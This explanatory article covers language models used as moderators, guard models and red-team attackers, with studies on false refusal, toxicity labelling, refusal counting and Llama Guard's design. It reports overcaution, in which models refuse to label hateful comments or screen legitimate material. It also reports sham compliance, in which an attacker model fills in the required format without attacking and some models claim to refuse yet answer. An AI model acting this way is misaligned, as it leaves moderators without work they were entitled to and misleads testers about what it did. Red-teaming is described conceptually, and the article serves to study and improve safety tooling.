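# Safety-tuned language models as moderators, harm classifiers and red-team attackers

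## The three jobs, and how safety tuning can interfere with them

A large language model is a program trained on a huge body of text to produce more text. Most models the public uses have also had safety tuning, later training that teaches a model to decline or redirect harmful requests. Website operators and AI developers use these models for protective work, much of which involves harmful material. A moderator has to read insults to remove them, and a tester has to write attacks to find out whether they succeed. Training that steers a model away from such material might make it worse at this work.

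### The jobs

Moderation is the oldest of the jobs. When a reader posts "Only an idiot would believe this article" in a newspaper's comment section, a moderator has to decide whether it is a personal insult, which the paper removes, or rough criticism, which it allows. The answer depends on the policy, which is the written set of categories and rules for what a moderator must flag. Researchers do the same work when they label thousands of comments for a study.

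Classifying a chatbot's inputs and outputs is close to moderation, but it happens while a user waits. Suppose a child asks a homework helper how to make a fake ID. A classifier checks the question and then the chatbot's draft reply, and returns a verdict on each. OpenAI's guide to its moderation models suggests using the results to filter content, send a request for review or act against an account. A language model fine-tuned to return such verdicts, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is called a guard model. Some guard models come with a fixed list of harms, while OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes one that applies whatever policy the developer supplies. Training guard models requires harmful examples, which developers may ask another language model to write.

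The remaining job is red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. For example, a shop might tell its chatbot never to give out a certain discount code, then test whether a customer could talk it into doing so. In the automated version, an attacker model writes the messages, a target model receives them, and a judge model scores the result. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a dedicated attacker that OpenAI trained. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its training taught it to refuse. A prompt injection is an input that makes a model follow instructions it should not obey, often from inside a web page, file or tool result. Testers report an attack success rate, which is the share of test goals for which at least one attack produces the prohibited behaviour within a stated number of tries. If testers make up to ten tries at each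 of 50 goals and succeed on 20 of them, the rate is 40% at ten tries. An attacker who makes more tries gets a higher rate against the same target.

Moderators and guard models need different metrics. Suppose 20 of 100 comments break the policy, and a moderator flags 24 comments, 16 that break the policy and 8 that are harmless. Recall, the share of harmful items flagged, is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 16 out of 24, or 67%. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless items flagged, is 8 out of 80, or 10%. Precision depends heavily on how common the harmful comments are. If only 20 of 1,000 comments broke the policy, a moderator with the same recall and false-positive rate would still catch 16, but it would wrongly flag 98, and precision would fall to 14%.

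### From base model to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection that includes a lot of abuse. The resulting base model hasn't been trained to refuse requests or to answer them, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers then fine-tune it on instructions paired with good answers, which makes it useful for harmful requests as well as harmless ones. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave 50 malicious instructions to a LLaMA model fine-tuned only on general-purpose examples, and 44 of the responses were unsafe.

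Safety tuning is meant to fix this. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI did it for GPT-5. In a supervised stage, a model sees a sensitive prompt together with the relevant safety rules, reasons about the rules and answers. A judge model throws out the unsafe answers. The developers then train on what is left with the rules deleted from the prompt, so that the model learns to apply them without being shown them. A reinforcement-learning stage follows, in which the model earns a reward for each answer. OpenAI's older method based the reward on whether the model had correctly refused. The newer one multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

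*r = h × s*

Here *h* is helpfulness and *s* is compliance with the safety rules. A detailed answer with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0 gets a reward of 0, while a vaguer but harmless one with *h* = 0.5 and *s* = 1 gets 0.5. The model therefore learns to give partial, general help where it would previously have refused.

A model trained this way learns its developer's idea of harm, which was formed without reference to the newspaper's comment policy. It also learns that idea imperfectly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists several reasons why the company's models depart from its published rules: training lags behind revisions to the rules, it cannot cover every situation, and a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

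Some models lack this layer. A helpful-only model is one that its developer has trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 defines its helpful-only versions slightly differently, as models with the safeguards and harmlessness training removed. Anthropic tested several of them during development to track the growth of dangerous capabilities, since it could learn little from a model that refused the test questions. Companies normally keep such versions in-house. An uncensored model is publicly available, and either never had much safety tuning or had its refusals removed by third parties. Mistral's first 7B instruction model is an example. After researchers showed Mistral some of the model's unsafe answers, the company added a note to the release saying that the model was intentionally unmoderated.

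### The early trade-off

Bianchi and colleagues tested how much safety tuning a model needs by adding between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and training three small open models on the mixtures. Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples made the models much less harmful, with no visible loss on standard ability tests. With 2,000, the LLaMA model gave over-cautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, like "how can I kill weeds?"

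Those 50 questions came from an early version of *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test suite for measuring false refusal, which means declining a legitimate task, usually because the text resembles something harmful. The full suite has 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe counterparts, which differ from the safe ones by small edits (killing a Python process becomes killing a person). Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It did worst on violent words in an innocent setting, such as a video game, where it fully refused 24 of 25 questions. Without the standing instructions, it fully refused 14% of the safe questions. Mistral's unmoderated model fully refused only two of the 250, but it also complied with even the most unsafe prompts. Röttger and colleagues attributed the false refusals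 to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words.

Bianchi and colleagues suspected that over-caution arose because their training data held too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) provides evidence for another cause. Kim and Kim fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the safety answers. When those answers opened with a stock apology and then gave reasons, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe questions. When they gave the reasons without the apology, it answered 71%. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one benchmark and rose from 2% to 6% on another. So at least in small models, a fair part of the over-caution comes from stock apologies in the training data.

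Newer models have little room left to improve on the early false-refusal tests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six production models on a collection of false-refusal suites that included XSTest and found the classic ones close to saturated.

### Causing harm and examining it

XSTest and its successors test chatbots with questions. A moderation request differs because it contains actual harmful text, which the model has to assess.

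Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word, as in calling someone an idiot, and mentioning it, as in reporting that a reader called someone an idiot. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could make this distinction in counterspeech, meaning replies that quote a hateful or false claim to rebut it. GPT-4, the best of the three models tested, mistook 20% of the replies to hate speech for hate speech. In moderation, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the counterspeech where it had confused use and mention, compared with 4.5% where it had told them apart. These models are long obsolete, but the distinction still matters for anyone who writes a moderation prompt.

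Any harmful language in a moderation request is mentioned, not used. The operator pastes in a comment that already exists and the model only has to label it, so refusing protects nobody.

Writing training examples or attacks is harder to defend on these grounds, since the model has to produce new text that would cause harm if somebody sent it. A tester and a vandal might type the same request and differ only in where they send the output, which the model usually has no way to check. OpenAI's post on its Model Spec acknowledges that an assistant rarely has information about a user's full situation, how its answer will be used, or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. Refusing to write an attack may therefore be a reasonable guess that happens to be wrong, whereas refusing to label a comment is plainly a mistake. A developer should expect refusals to write attacks to be harder to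 overcome.

### Three kinds of interference

Outright refusal is the easiest failure to notice, but a model's measured recall can depend heavily on how refusals are counted. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) asked language models to screen 200 biological sequences, half of them safe stand-ins for toxins and half benign. Claude Opus 4.8 returned a verdict on 82 of the benign sequences but only 29 of the stand-ins, and it judged 11 of those 29 (38%) hazardous. Its recall is therefore 38% if refusals are excluded, 11% if refused sequences are let through, and 82% if refusals count as flags, although counting them as flags also flags 18% of the benign sequences. Because the model refused mostly on the stand-ins, excluding refusals would have hidden most of the stand-ins it failed to identify as hazardous.

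The provider's usage filter, rather than the model, may be blocking a request. This happened with requests to Opus in an earlier run by Ali and colleagues. Rewording the policy or using a better model behind the same filter may not solve the problem, so developers need to log filter blocks and model refusals separately.

Shifted judgement is harder to see, because every item gets an answer. In one form, a model might rank comments correctly by severity but start flagging at too low a level, which the developer can fix by raising the cut-off. In the other, the model might apply a built-in idea of harm that differs from the policy. For example, a site might allow swearing between friends but ban polite arguments that some group does not belong in the country. If a model ranks the swearing as worse, changing the cut-off won't help, because any cut-off that catches the arguments will also catch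 the swearing.

Models err in different directions. In the hate-speech part of the use–mention test by Gligorić and colleagues, GPT-4 wrongly took 20% of mentions for uses and missed 4% of real uses, while the figures for GPT-3.5-turbo were 7% and 20%. Safety tuning is not clearly the cause, because the same test included a GPT-3.5 variant without reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage in which people's ratings of answers are used to adjust the model, and its average error was if anything higher.

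Another problem is sham compliance, where the output has the right form but no useful content. *ATTCK-R* (2026) reports both this and open refusal from Llama-3.3-70B in the attacker's role. Sometimes the model declined and broke the required format, which halted the program. At other times it filled in every required field, including a plan and a next message, but never attempted an attack, and a long, pointless conversation with the target followed. It is harder for software to enforce effort than format, and the experimenters ended up using only attackers from the Qwen-3 family. A sham attacker can mislead a tester because it produces a low attack success rate, just as a robust target would.

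Outside red-teaming, too, models don't always do what their responses claim. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, note that models sometimes silently reinterpret a request as a harmless one, and sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway. They therefore scored 16 models on what each response contained, regardless of what it claimed. The move from flat refusals to partial answers may make this failure more common. OpenAI's newer reward encourages general, non-operational guidance on sensitive requests, so a developer who asked for a realistic test attack could receive a bland one and record it as realistic.

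None of this requires the model to intend to deceive. A weak attack can also come from a model that is bad at attacking, and the output looks the same either way. To tell trained reluctance from lack of skill, a developer needs a comparison, ideally with a version of the same model that had no safety tuning.

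## Labelling toxic text with a general-purpose chat model

A newspaper that wants to know which of last month's 10,000 reader comments break its rules on hate speech can quickly find out by sending each comment to a general-purpose chat model, such as Claude or GPT, with the rules and a request for a label. More organisations are likely to try this soon because Google's Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service that platforms and researchers have used for years, closes at the end of 2026. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) expect language models to replace it.

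The model may refuse to label one of the newspaper's comments, flag a comment that the policy allows (over-flagging), or pass one that the policy forbids (under-flagging). These failures need separate counts because they need different remedies. A program can send an unlabelled comment to a person, but wrong labels may call for a new threshold, policy or model.

### Writing the policy and fixing the output

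The policy in the prompt should define what counts as a violation and what doesn't, preferably with borderline examples from the site's own comments. Without a definition, the model has to apply whatever standard of toxicity it learned in training.

The wording of the prompt can greatly change which comments a model flags. Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's models, label about 22,000 comments from Reddit conversations that other researchers had found by searching for hateful keywords. Human annotators had marked 23.6% of the comments as hate speech. When the prompt asked about toxicity, Haiku flagged 47.6% of all comments and 33.1% of those without hate speech. When it asked about hate speech, Haiku flagged 14.8% of all comments and 5.8% of those without hate speech. These figures imply that the narrower question also cut recall, the share of hate speech flagged, from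 roughly 95% to 44%. Some of the extra flags under the toxicity prompt were fair, since an insult can be toxic without being hateful. But a site that banned only hate speech would have wrongly flagged many comments with that prompt, and would have missed more than half of the hate speech with the narrower one.

Adding detailed definitions to the prompt makes some models more accurate and others less so. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether moderation systems could recognise reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. They used 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs, and at least five annotators from the relevant community had judged each post. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.11 to 0.27 for four systems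 but lowered it for two others, Llama 3 and WildChat.

Even the gains came partly from greater leniency overall. ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, reads its policy from the prompt. When Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's average estimated probability that a post broke the policy fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

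The definitions had a larger effect on the models' explanations. Words from the definition of reclaimed use became common in those explanations, whether the models labelled a post reclaimed or derogatory. An explanation that echoes the policy is therefore not evidence that the model applied it.

The output should be in a form that a program can check, such as one label from a fixed list. Including an option for unclear cases helps because the model can then indicate uncertainty. The prompt should also mark where the comment begins and ends, in case the comment contains instructions to the model. Sending one comment per request costs more than sending fifty at a time, but a refusal then loses one label instead of fifty.

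Asking for a score also helps, because the developer can then choose the cut-off. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, asked four chat models for both a score and a yes-or-no verdict on artificial sentences about 125 groups. The score at which "no" turned into "yes" depended on the group. For Mistral Large, it was around 0.4 for sentences about Christians and above 0.6 for sentences containing slurs against Black people. Applying a single cut-off to the scores removes this inconsistency, although the scores may still be uneven across groups.

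### How often models refuse

In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) measured how often nine models refused a related task, rewriting hate speech without the hate. The prompt was a one-line request to detoxify a text while preserving its meaning, and the texts were roughly 47,000 English posts from three collections. The models refused between 3.7% and 20.1% of the time on ParaDetox, and between 2.7% and 16.9% on a collection by Davidson and colleagues. On HateXplain, the highest refusal rate was 32.5%.

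Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, had the lowest refusal rate on ParaDetox and the highest on HateXplain. So a model's refusal rate on one collection may be a poor guide to its rate on another, and a newspaper needs to measure refusals on its own comments. Im and colleagues suspect that models refused more often on HateXplain because its posts name so many social groups.

To find out which subjects set off refusals, they calculated a bias ratio for each category of post:

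*bias ratio = category's share of refusals ÷ category's share of all posts*

Posts about nationality made up 1.63 times as large a share of the refusals as of the collection. The ratio was 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology and only 0.81 for gender and sex. Refused posts also tended to have higher toxicity scores than the rest of their collection. Swearing seemed to matter less, since only about 20% of the refused HateXplain posts contained a swear word.

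This pattern is a problem for moderators, because attacks on people's nationality or religion are a large part of what hate-speech policies are meant to catch. If the newspaper discards refusals, it will undercount abuse of some groups more than abuse of others.

The refusal rates that Im and colleagues report for rewriting are probably higher than a moderator would see when using a model to label text. A model that rewrites an insult has to produce new text, some of which may still be insulting, while a model that labels one only has to return a word or a letter. Im and colleagues also counted a rewrite with added moralising as a refusal.

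There is less evidence from labelling itself. Fasching and Lelkes report that Mistral Large, a 2024 model, frequently refused to score sentences containing pejorative terms. Yue and Vance found much less of a problem with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on ordinary news comments. It failed at least once to choose one of the offered options in 198 of 13,665 sampled comment threads (1.4%), though some of these failures may not have been refusals. In those threads, 9% of comments were toxic, compared with 7.5% in the rest of the sample, so the missing labels were slightly skewed towards toxic material. The skew was far stronger in the biological screening test by Ali and colleagues, where Claude Opus 4.8 refused mostly on the stand-ins for toxins.

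### Counting refusals

Refusals are hard to count. A common method is to search for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and then ask another language model to judge what the search misses. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) used this method on 26 models' responses to survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa. Three people then read 500 of the responses that the judge had called refusals. By majority vote, they found that 136 (27.2%) contained an answer.

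Zahraei and colleagues also wrote a rule-based screen to find such mistakes, and checked it against the same 500 responses. The human majority agreed with the screen on 123 of the 138 responses it marked as probable mistakes, and on every response it marked as a clear refusal. Of all 218,901 responses that the judge labelled as refusals, the screen marked 79,818 (36.5%) as probably not genuine.

Many of the disputed responses were half-refusals. A response might include a disclaimer about having no survey data and then give an estimate of 3. Another might begin with a refusal to give personal opinions, followed by a "hypothetical" answer that was exactly what the question had asked for. Sometimes the prompt called for an answer from a resident of some country, but the response was written as an AI assistant, and the judge misclassified it as a refusal. The errors were concentrated in a few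 models with long-winded responses. For one of these models, FANAR-1.9B, correcting the errors reduced the apparent gap between refusrates on sensitive and harmless questions from 20.5 percentage points to 1.9. The 36.5% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to moderation, where the questions and answers are quite different.

Refusal rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers define refusal differently. If a model lectures the user about hateful language and then does the task, Im and colleagues would count that as a refusal, but it would count as an answer under the correction by Zahraei and colleagues. Automatic judging adds further noise. When Im and colleagues checked 200 outputs, two people agreed with each other noticeably more often than either agreed with the judge model.

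A fixed output format avoids most of this trouble. If the required field contains a valid label, the program can accept it, whatever else the model wrote. If it doesn't, the program can retry once and, if that fails too, record whether the cause was a refusal by the model, a block by the provider's filter, or a formatting error. Somebody should read a few dozen responses of each kind, because a program that wrongly records other failures as refusals can make the model look more cautious than it is.

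An invented example shows why the count matters. Of the newspaper's 10,000 comments, 1,000 are hateful. The model refuses to label 200 hateful comments and 100 harmless ones. It flags 85% of the hateful comments that it does label (680 of 800) and 5% of the harmless ones (445 of 8,900). The newspaper's results depend on what it does with the 300 refusals:

| Treatment of refusals | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
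|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 85% | 60.4% | 5.0% |
| Count them as not hateful | 68% | 60.4% | 4.9% |
| Count them as hateful | 88% | 61.8% | 6.1% |
| Send them to a person who judges them all correctly | 88% | 66.4% | 4.9% |

Dropping the refusals gives a recall of 85%, but this excludes the fifth of hateful comments that the model refused to label. If the website publishes whatever the model doesn't flag, those comments count as misses and recall falls to 68%. Dropping the refusals also distorts research, because hateful comments make up 10% of the original data but only 8.2% of what is left (800 of 9,700).

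Counting refusals as flags raises precision slightly because two thirds of the refused comments are hateful, a higher proportion than among the comments the model flagged. But the website would then remove 100 more harmless comments. Sending all 300 refused comments to a person gives the highest precision and matches the best recall and false-positive rate in the table. This is practical here because the model refused only 3% of the comments.

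The overall refusal rate of 3% is misleading because the model refused 20% of the hateful comments and about 1% of the harmless ones. The newspaper can discover this difference only by comparing refusals with human labels, and it should report both rates. It can also try to reduce refusals by stating in the prompt that the text comes from a moderation queue and by including the full policy. Chance and Chang cite earlier work in which including a policy in the prompt reduced refusals to label hate speech.

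### Setting the threshold

When a model does label every comment, it may still flag far too many. Yue and Vance compared seven language models with human raters on Civil Comments, an archive of comments from news websites. The full set had 1.25 million comments, most with four raters. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic or very toxic, and 7.6% of comments met that standard. Claude Haiku flagged 22%, and Claude Sonnet, which labelled a 5% sample, flagged 27%.

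On that sample, Haiku caught about 65% of the toxic comments and flagged 19% of the others. Because toxic comments were rare, only about one in five of its flags was right by the raters' standard. It agreed with the raters on about 80% of comments, which sounds better than it is. Researchers often correct for chance agreement with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

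If Haiku and the raters had flagged comments at random, each at their actual rate, they would have agreed about 74% of the time. Haiku's kappa was therefore only 0.24, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Setting a threshold fixes part of the problem. Yue and Vance also asked Haiku and Sonnet to score each comment's toxicity from 0 to 100, then flagged the highest-scoring comments, as many as the human raters had called toxic. Kappa rose to 0.31 for Haiku and 0.33 for Sonnet. The scoring prompt used a different definition of toxicity, so the threshold may not account for all of the improvement. A developer usually doesn't know the true share of toxic comments, but a few hundred human labels give a good idea of where to set the threshold. With the threshold that gave the highest kappa on 500 labelled comments, Haiku flagged 8.2%, close to the raters'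 rate.

The original prompt allowed much less adjustment because it offered only four answers, from "not toxic" to "very toxic". Flagging only the comments that Haiku labelled "very toxic" reduced the share of comments flagged to 0.9%, but caught only 6.1% of the toxic ones.

A sample of 500 is less informative about recall. At this rate it would contain about 38 toxic comments, so a measured recall of 65% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. The developer can do better by giving human reviewers more of the comments that the model scores highly, then correcting for the uneven sampling. If reviewers read one in 10 flagged comments and one in 100 of the rest, each flagged comment they read counts as 10 and each unflagged one as 100. The sample has to include some unflagged comments to show how many toxic comments the model misses.

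### Errors that a threshold leaves behind

Much of the over-flagging on Civil Comments came from the models treating the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Among comments that raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no second-person words and 51% of those with four or more. An individual human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

Haiku flagged comments that say "you" more often partly because of the word itself, not only because such comments are ruder. When Yue and Vance replaced "you" with "they" in replies deep in a thread that nearly all raters had found harmless, Haiku's flag rate fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. Changing "they" to "you" in other comments raised the rate.

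Even with a stricter threshold, so that it flagged only as many comments as the raters had, each of the seven models was still 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag a non-toxic comment with at least four second-person words as one with none. A website using such a model would interfere most with readers who were talking to each other.

A researcher using Haiku's labels could wrongly conclude that toxicity rises deeper in a thread. Haiku's labels showed it rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, because deeper replies contain the word "you" more often, while the human labels showed it falling by 0.12 points.

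Obvious fixes to the prompt made this bias worse. When Yue and Vance told Haiku that addressing somebody is not in itself toxic, the gap between its trend and the human one grew from 1.24 to about 1.5 points per level. Letting the model reason at length before answering widened the gap to 2.07. Adding eight labelled examples slightly improved overall agreement (kappa rose from 0.25 to 0.27) but also widened the gap, so a developer who judged each new prompt by overall agreement would have chosen one with a larger bias. Yue and Vance didn't compare these models with versions that lacked safety tuning, so the bias may come from some other part of their training.

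### Checking groups, languages and models

Overall agreement can hide a bias like this, so the developer should measure refusals, recall and the false-positive rate separately for each group the comments discuss. Reclaimed slurs are a good test, because a model that reacts to the word alone will wrongly flag comments by the people the policy is meant to protect.

Chance and Chang tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems on their 300 posts, with Perspective as a baseline. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs combined. It was lowest for the slur against Black people, where nearly every system did worse than chance and the highest kappa was 0.04. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems were more accurate than that, and only with definitions in the prompt.

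WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed post. The test was a little unfair because WildGuard's developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, and Chance and Chang counted a post as labelled derogatory whenever the model reported a harmful request. OpenAI's moderation service often gave high hate or harassment scores to reclaimed posts but gave scores near zero to many derogatory posts containing the slur against women, so moving the threshold can't fix both kinds of error at once.

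Models also need to be checked separately in each language. Im and colleagues repeated their rewriting test with five models in five other languages. Gemma 2 refused to rewrite more than 40% of the Spanish posts, while GPT-4o mini refused 0.44% of the Chinese ones. The posts came from different collections, so language may not explain the whole difference.

Models refuse less often in Chinese, so Im and colleagues translated English HateXplain posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini rewrite them, and translated the results back. Refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. Using this method for moderation is risky. The researchers think models refuse less in Chinese because they are worse at detecting harmful content in it. If so, they would also miss hateful comments when labelling. Translation may also lose the slang or coded insult that made a comment hateful.

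The choice of model can matter as much as the group or language. Fasching and Lelkes built more than 1.3 million sentences from templates and ran them through seven systems: four chat models, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and Perspective. Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some" with one of the 125 groups and one of 55 hateful phrases, usually followed by a call for exclusion or harm. Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service.

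Those averages exaggerate the disagreement, because a 0.5 from one system may lead to the same decision as a 0.9 from another. The systems also disagreed about which groups' abuse was worse, which is stronger evidence that they differ. Rescaling the scores would not make Mistral's and OpenAI's services agree, for example. Mistral's gave similar average scores to attacks on Christians (0.97) and on "woke people" (0.94). OpenAI's gave 0.81 to the attacks on Christians and 0.42 to the same attacks on "woke people", barely above the 0.40 at which it seemed to start flagging.

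Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's service disagreed most about sentences that paired a slur with praise, such as "all [slur] are great people". For slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave these sentences scores of at least 0.855, while OpenAI's service gave them at most 0.142. Neither is obviously wrong, since a site might reasonably ban the word in any context or only when somebody uses it to attack, so moderators need to specify which rule applies in their policy.

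The exact scores are of little use now because these systems date from 2024 and template sentences are cruder than real comments. But a site that changes its model may unintentionally change its rules, so it should rerun its human-labelled sample before switching. Users may have no way of knowing that the rules have changed. Fasching notes in the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* that Facebook, Instagram and X don't make clear which models they use.

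### Whether a model should stop at harmful material

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, argue that a model should stop when it finds harmful material in a text, even if the task is harmless. They compare the model to a human translator and argue that a conscientious person would stop work and report the text. The code of ethics of one international translators' association requires members to turn down texts that could harm the public interest, and an American court convicted a man of supporting Al Qaeda partly for translating its propaganda.

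To see whether models do the same, Chu and colleagues had an uncensored model write harmful texts and kept 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged. They combined each text with nine ordinary tasks, including translating, summarising and explaining it, and used the same classifier to decide whether the results were harmful. The table shows how many of the nine tasks produced a harmful result, averaged over the texts:

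| Model | Harmful results per text, out of nine |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.04 |
| Qwen3 | 3.94 |
| Vicuna | 3.87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.20 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.91 |
| Gemma | 1.06 |
| Llama 2 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 | 0.18 |

Translation was the riskiest task, producing harmful results 51% of the time. Writing new posts on the text's topic was the safest, at 7%. GPT-5.2 produced more harmful results than GPT-4 Turbo, so newer models weren't reliably safer.

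The argument is strongest for something like bomb-making instructions, which a translation would make available to new readers. It is weaker for hateful propaganda, because a court or a historian may need an accurate translation. The measurements can't separate these cases, because they count an accurate translation of a hateful text as harmful whoever asked for it.

Classification wasn't one of the nine tasks, but the rule's effect on it is easy to work out. Suppose a model follows the rule literally and agrees exactly with the newspaper about what counts as hate speech. It would label the 9,000 harmless comments and refuse to label the 1,000 hateful ones. If the newspaper discarded the comments the model refused to label, it would have no hateful comments left to study, and if it published every comment the model didn't flag, it would publish all 1,000 hateful ones.

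If the newspaper treated every refusal as a flag, recall would be 100%, but only because the example assumes that the model and the newspaper agree about what is hateful. A real model would refuse whatever its developer had trained it to treat as harmful, regardless of the newspaper's policy. A refusal also would not indicate which rule a comment broke or how serious the violation was, and it would not provide a score to which the newspaper could apply a threshold.

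A narrower version of the rule, barring only harmful responses, avoids these problems. Chu and colleagues define the risk as a model carrying on with the task and generating a harmful response, and they want a person in that position to report the material. A moderation label is such a report, and the word "hateful" is not itself harmful. The narrower rule would still affect some moderation work, since a model that explains its label might repeat the worst parts of a comment. This is another reason to ask for only a label.

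The remedy that Chu and colleagues tested also depends on classification. They asked six models to check 94 hateful texts for safety before translating them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful translations fell from 100% to 28%, and the rates of the other five fell below 5%. The check requires a model to read a hateful text and return a verdict on it, which is the same task a moderator would give it. A model that had learned to refuse any task involving such a text couldn't do this.

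## Building a guard model that returns a verdict

Chu and colleagues ran their safety check with general-purpose chat models. A guard model only performs that check. In a product like the homework helper, the guard model has to be cheap and fast enough to run on every message, and a program has to be able to act on its verdict.

### How Llama Guard works

Many current guard models resemble Meta's Llama Guard. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, objected that moderation services such as Perspective enforced a fixed policy and didn't distinguish between a user's request and a chatbot's answer. They put the policy into a language model's prompt instead, and fine-tuned the model to apply it. The prompt has four parts:

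1. The policy, a numbered list of categories with descriptions of what is and isn't allowed. Meta's had six: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, illegal weapons, controlled substances, and suicide and self-harm.
2. The task, which is to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's.
3. The conversation.
4. The output format, which is "safe" or "unsafe" on one line and, if unsafe, the violated categories on the next.

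In one illustration, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The guard model should label the user's message "safe" and the chatbot's reply "unsafe", followed by the code for criminal planning.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they assign a probability to every possible next token. "Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token for Llama Guard, so a program can stop after one token and use its probability as a score:

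*score = P(first token is "unsafe")*

The developer can then choose a cut-off, as with a chat model's toxicity scores. If the prompt lists only one category, the score is for that category alone.

For training data, Inan and colleagues took the opening messages of conversations that Anthropic had collected for harmlessness research, and had one of Meta's models write replies. Meta's in-house red team labelled every message and every reply, producing 13,997 labelled pairs. Three quarters were used for training and the rest for testing. The categories were very uneven, with 3,915 messages about criminal planning but only 89 about suicide and self-harm. The test set would have included about 22 of those 89, too few to measure recall well.

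The guard model started as the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters. Training took 500 steps, roughly one pass through the data, on a single machine with eight GPUs.

Ordinary training on these labels would have taught the model Meta's policy, and it might then have applied that policy regardless of the one in the prompt. Inan and colleagues therefore altered the policy in some training prompts. In some, they deleted a random number of categories that the example didn't violate and kept the label. In others, they deleted every category it did violate and changed the label to "safe". For example, a message asking how to shoplift should be labelled "safe" if the prompt no longer includes criminal planning, but a model that has only learned that shoplifting is bad will get this wrong. They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model couldn't memorise them.

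It's less clear how closely the finished model followed a new policy. On a test set that OpenAI had labelled under its own rules, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's categories in the prompt and 0.847 with OpenAI's, on a scale where 1 means perfect precision at every level of recall. Adding two to four examples per category raised the score to 0.872. Switching to OpenAI's categories may have made little difference because the two policies mostly agree, or because the model still relied on what it had learned in training. Either way, a developer with an unusual policy has reason to include examples.

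### What the format does to refusals

A guard of this kind has little opportunity to refuse, because every training example ends in a verdict and none rewards a refusal. Training also has to teach the format. When Inan and colleagues gave the task to the original Llama 2 model, it produced only malformed output.

The software can remove most of the model's remaining opportunity to refuse by comparing only the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", even when an apology is the more likely opening. But this can hide refusals. Suppose a model gives 90% of its probability to the first word of an apology, 8% to "unsafe" and 2% to "safe". Counting only the two verdicts, the program would record 80% confidence that the message is unsafe, although the model would most likely have refused. Developers should log the combined probability of the two verdicts and look into messages where it is low.

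A guard model may inherit its idea of harm from the model it was built on, so shifted judgement can remain. Llama Guard had little safety tuning to inherit: its developers warn that it isn't safety-tuned for chat and may produce unsafe language if used as a chatbot. Many later guards start from chat models instead.

The mix of training examples also affects a guard's judgement. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes how doubling the proportion of safe examples made the model more permissive, moving some borderline cases from unsafe to safe. A developer can correct such general leniency by adjusting the cut-off, but a guard that ranks harms differently from the policy needs different training.

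### More data and more flexible labels

Training sets have grown about two-hundredfold since Llama Guard. Qwen3Guard's training set has 1.19 million examples, some labelled by people and others by a vote among several Qwen models. Many examples come in pairs with similar wording, such as "how to make a bomb" and "how to make a cake", so that the guard doesn't learn to treat "how to make" as a warning sign. The pairs are meant to prevent the same oversensitivity to particular words that XSTest found in chatbots.

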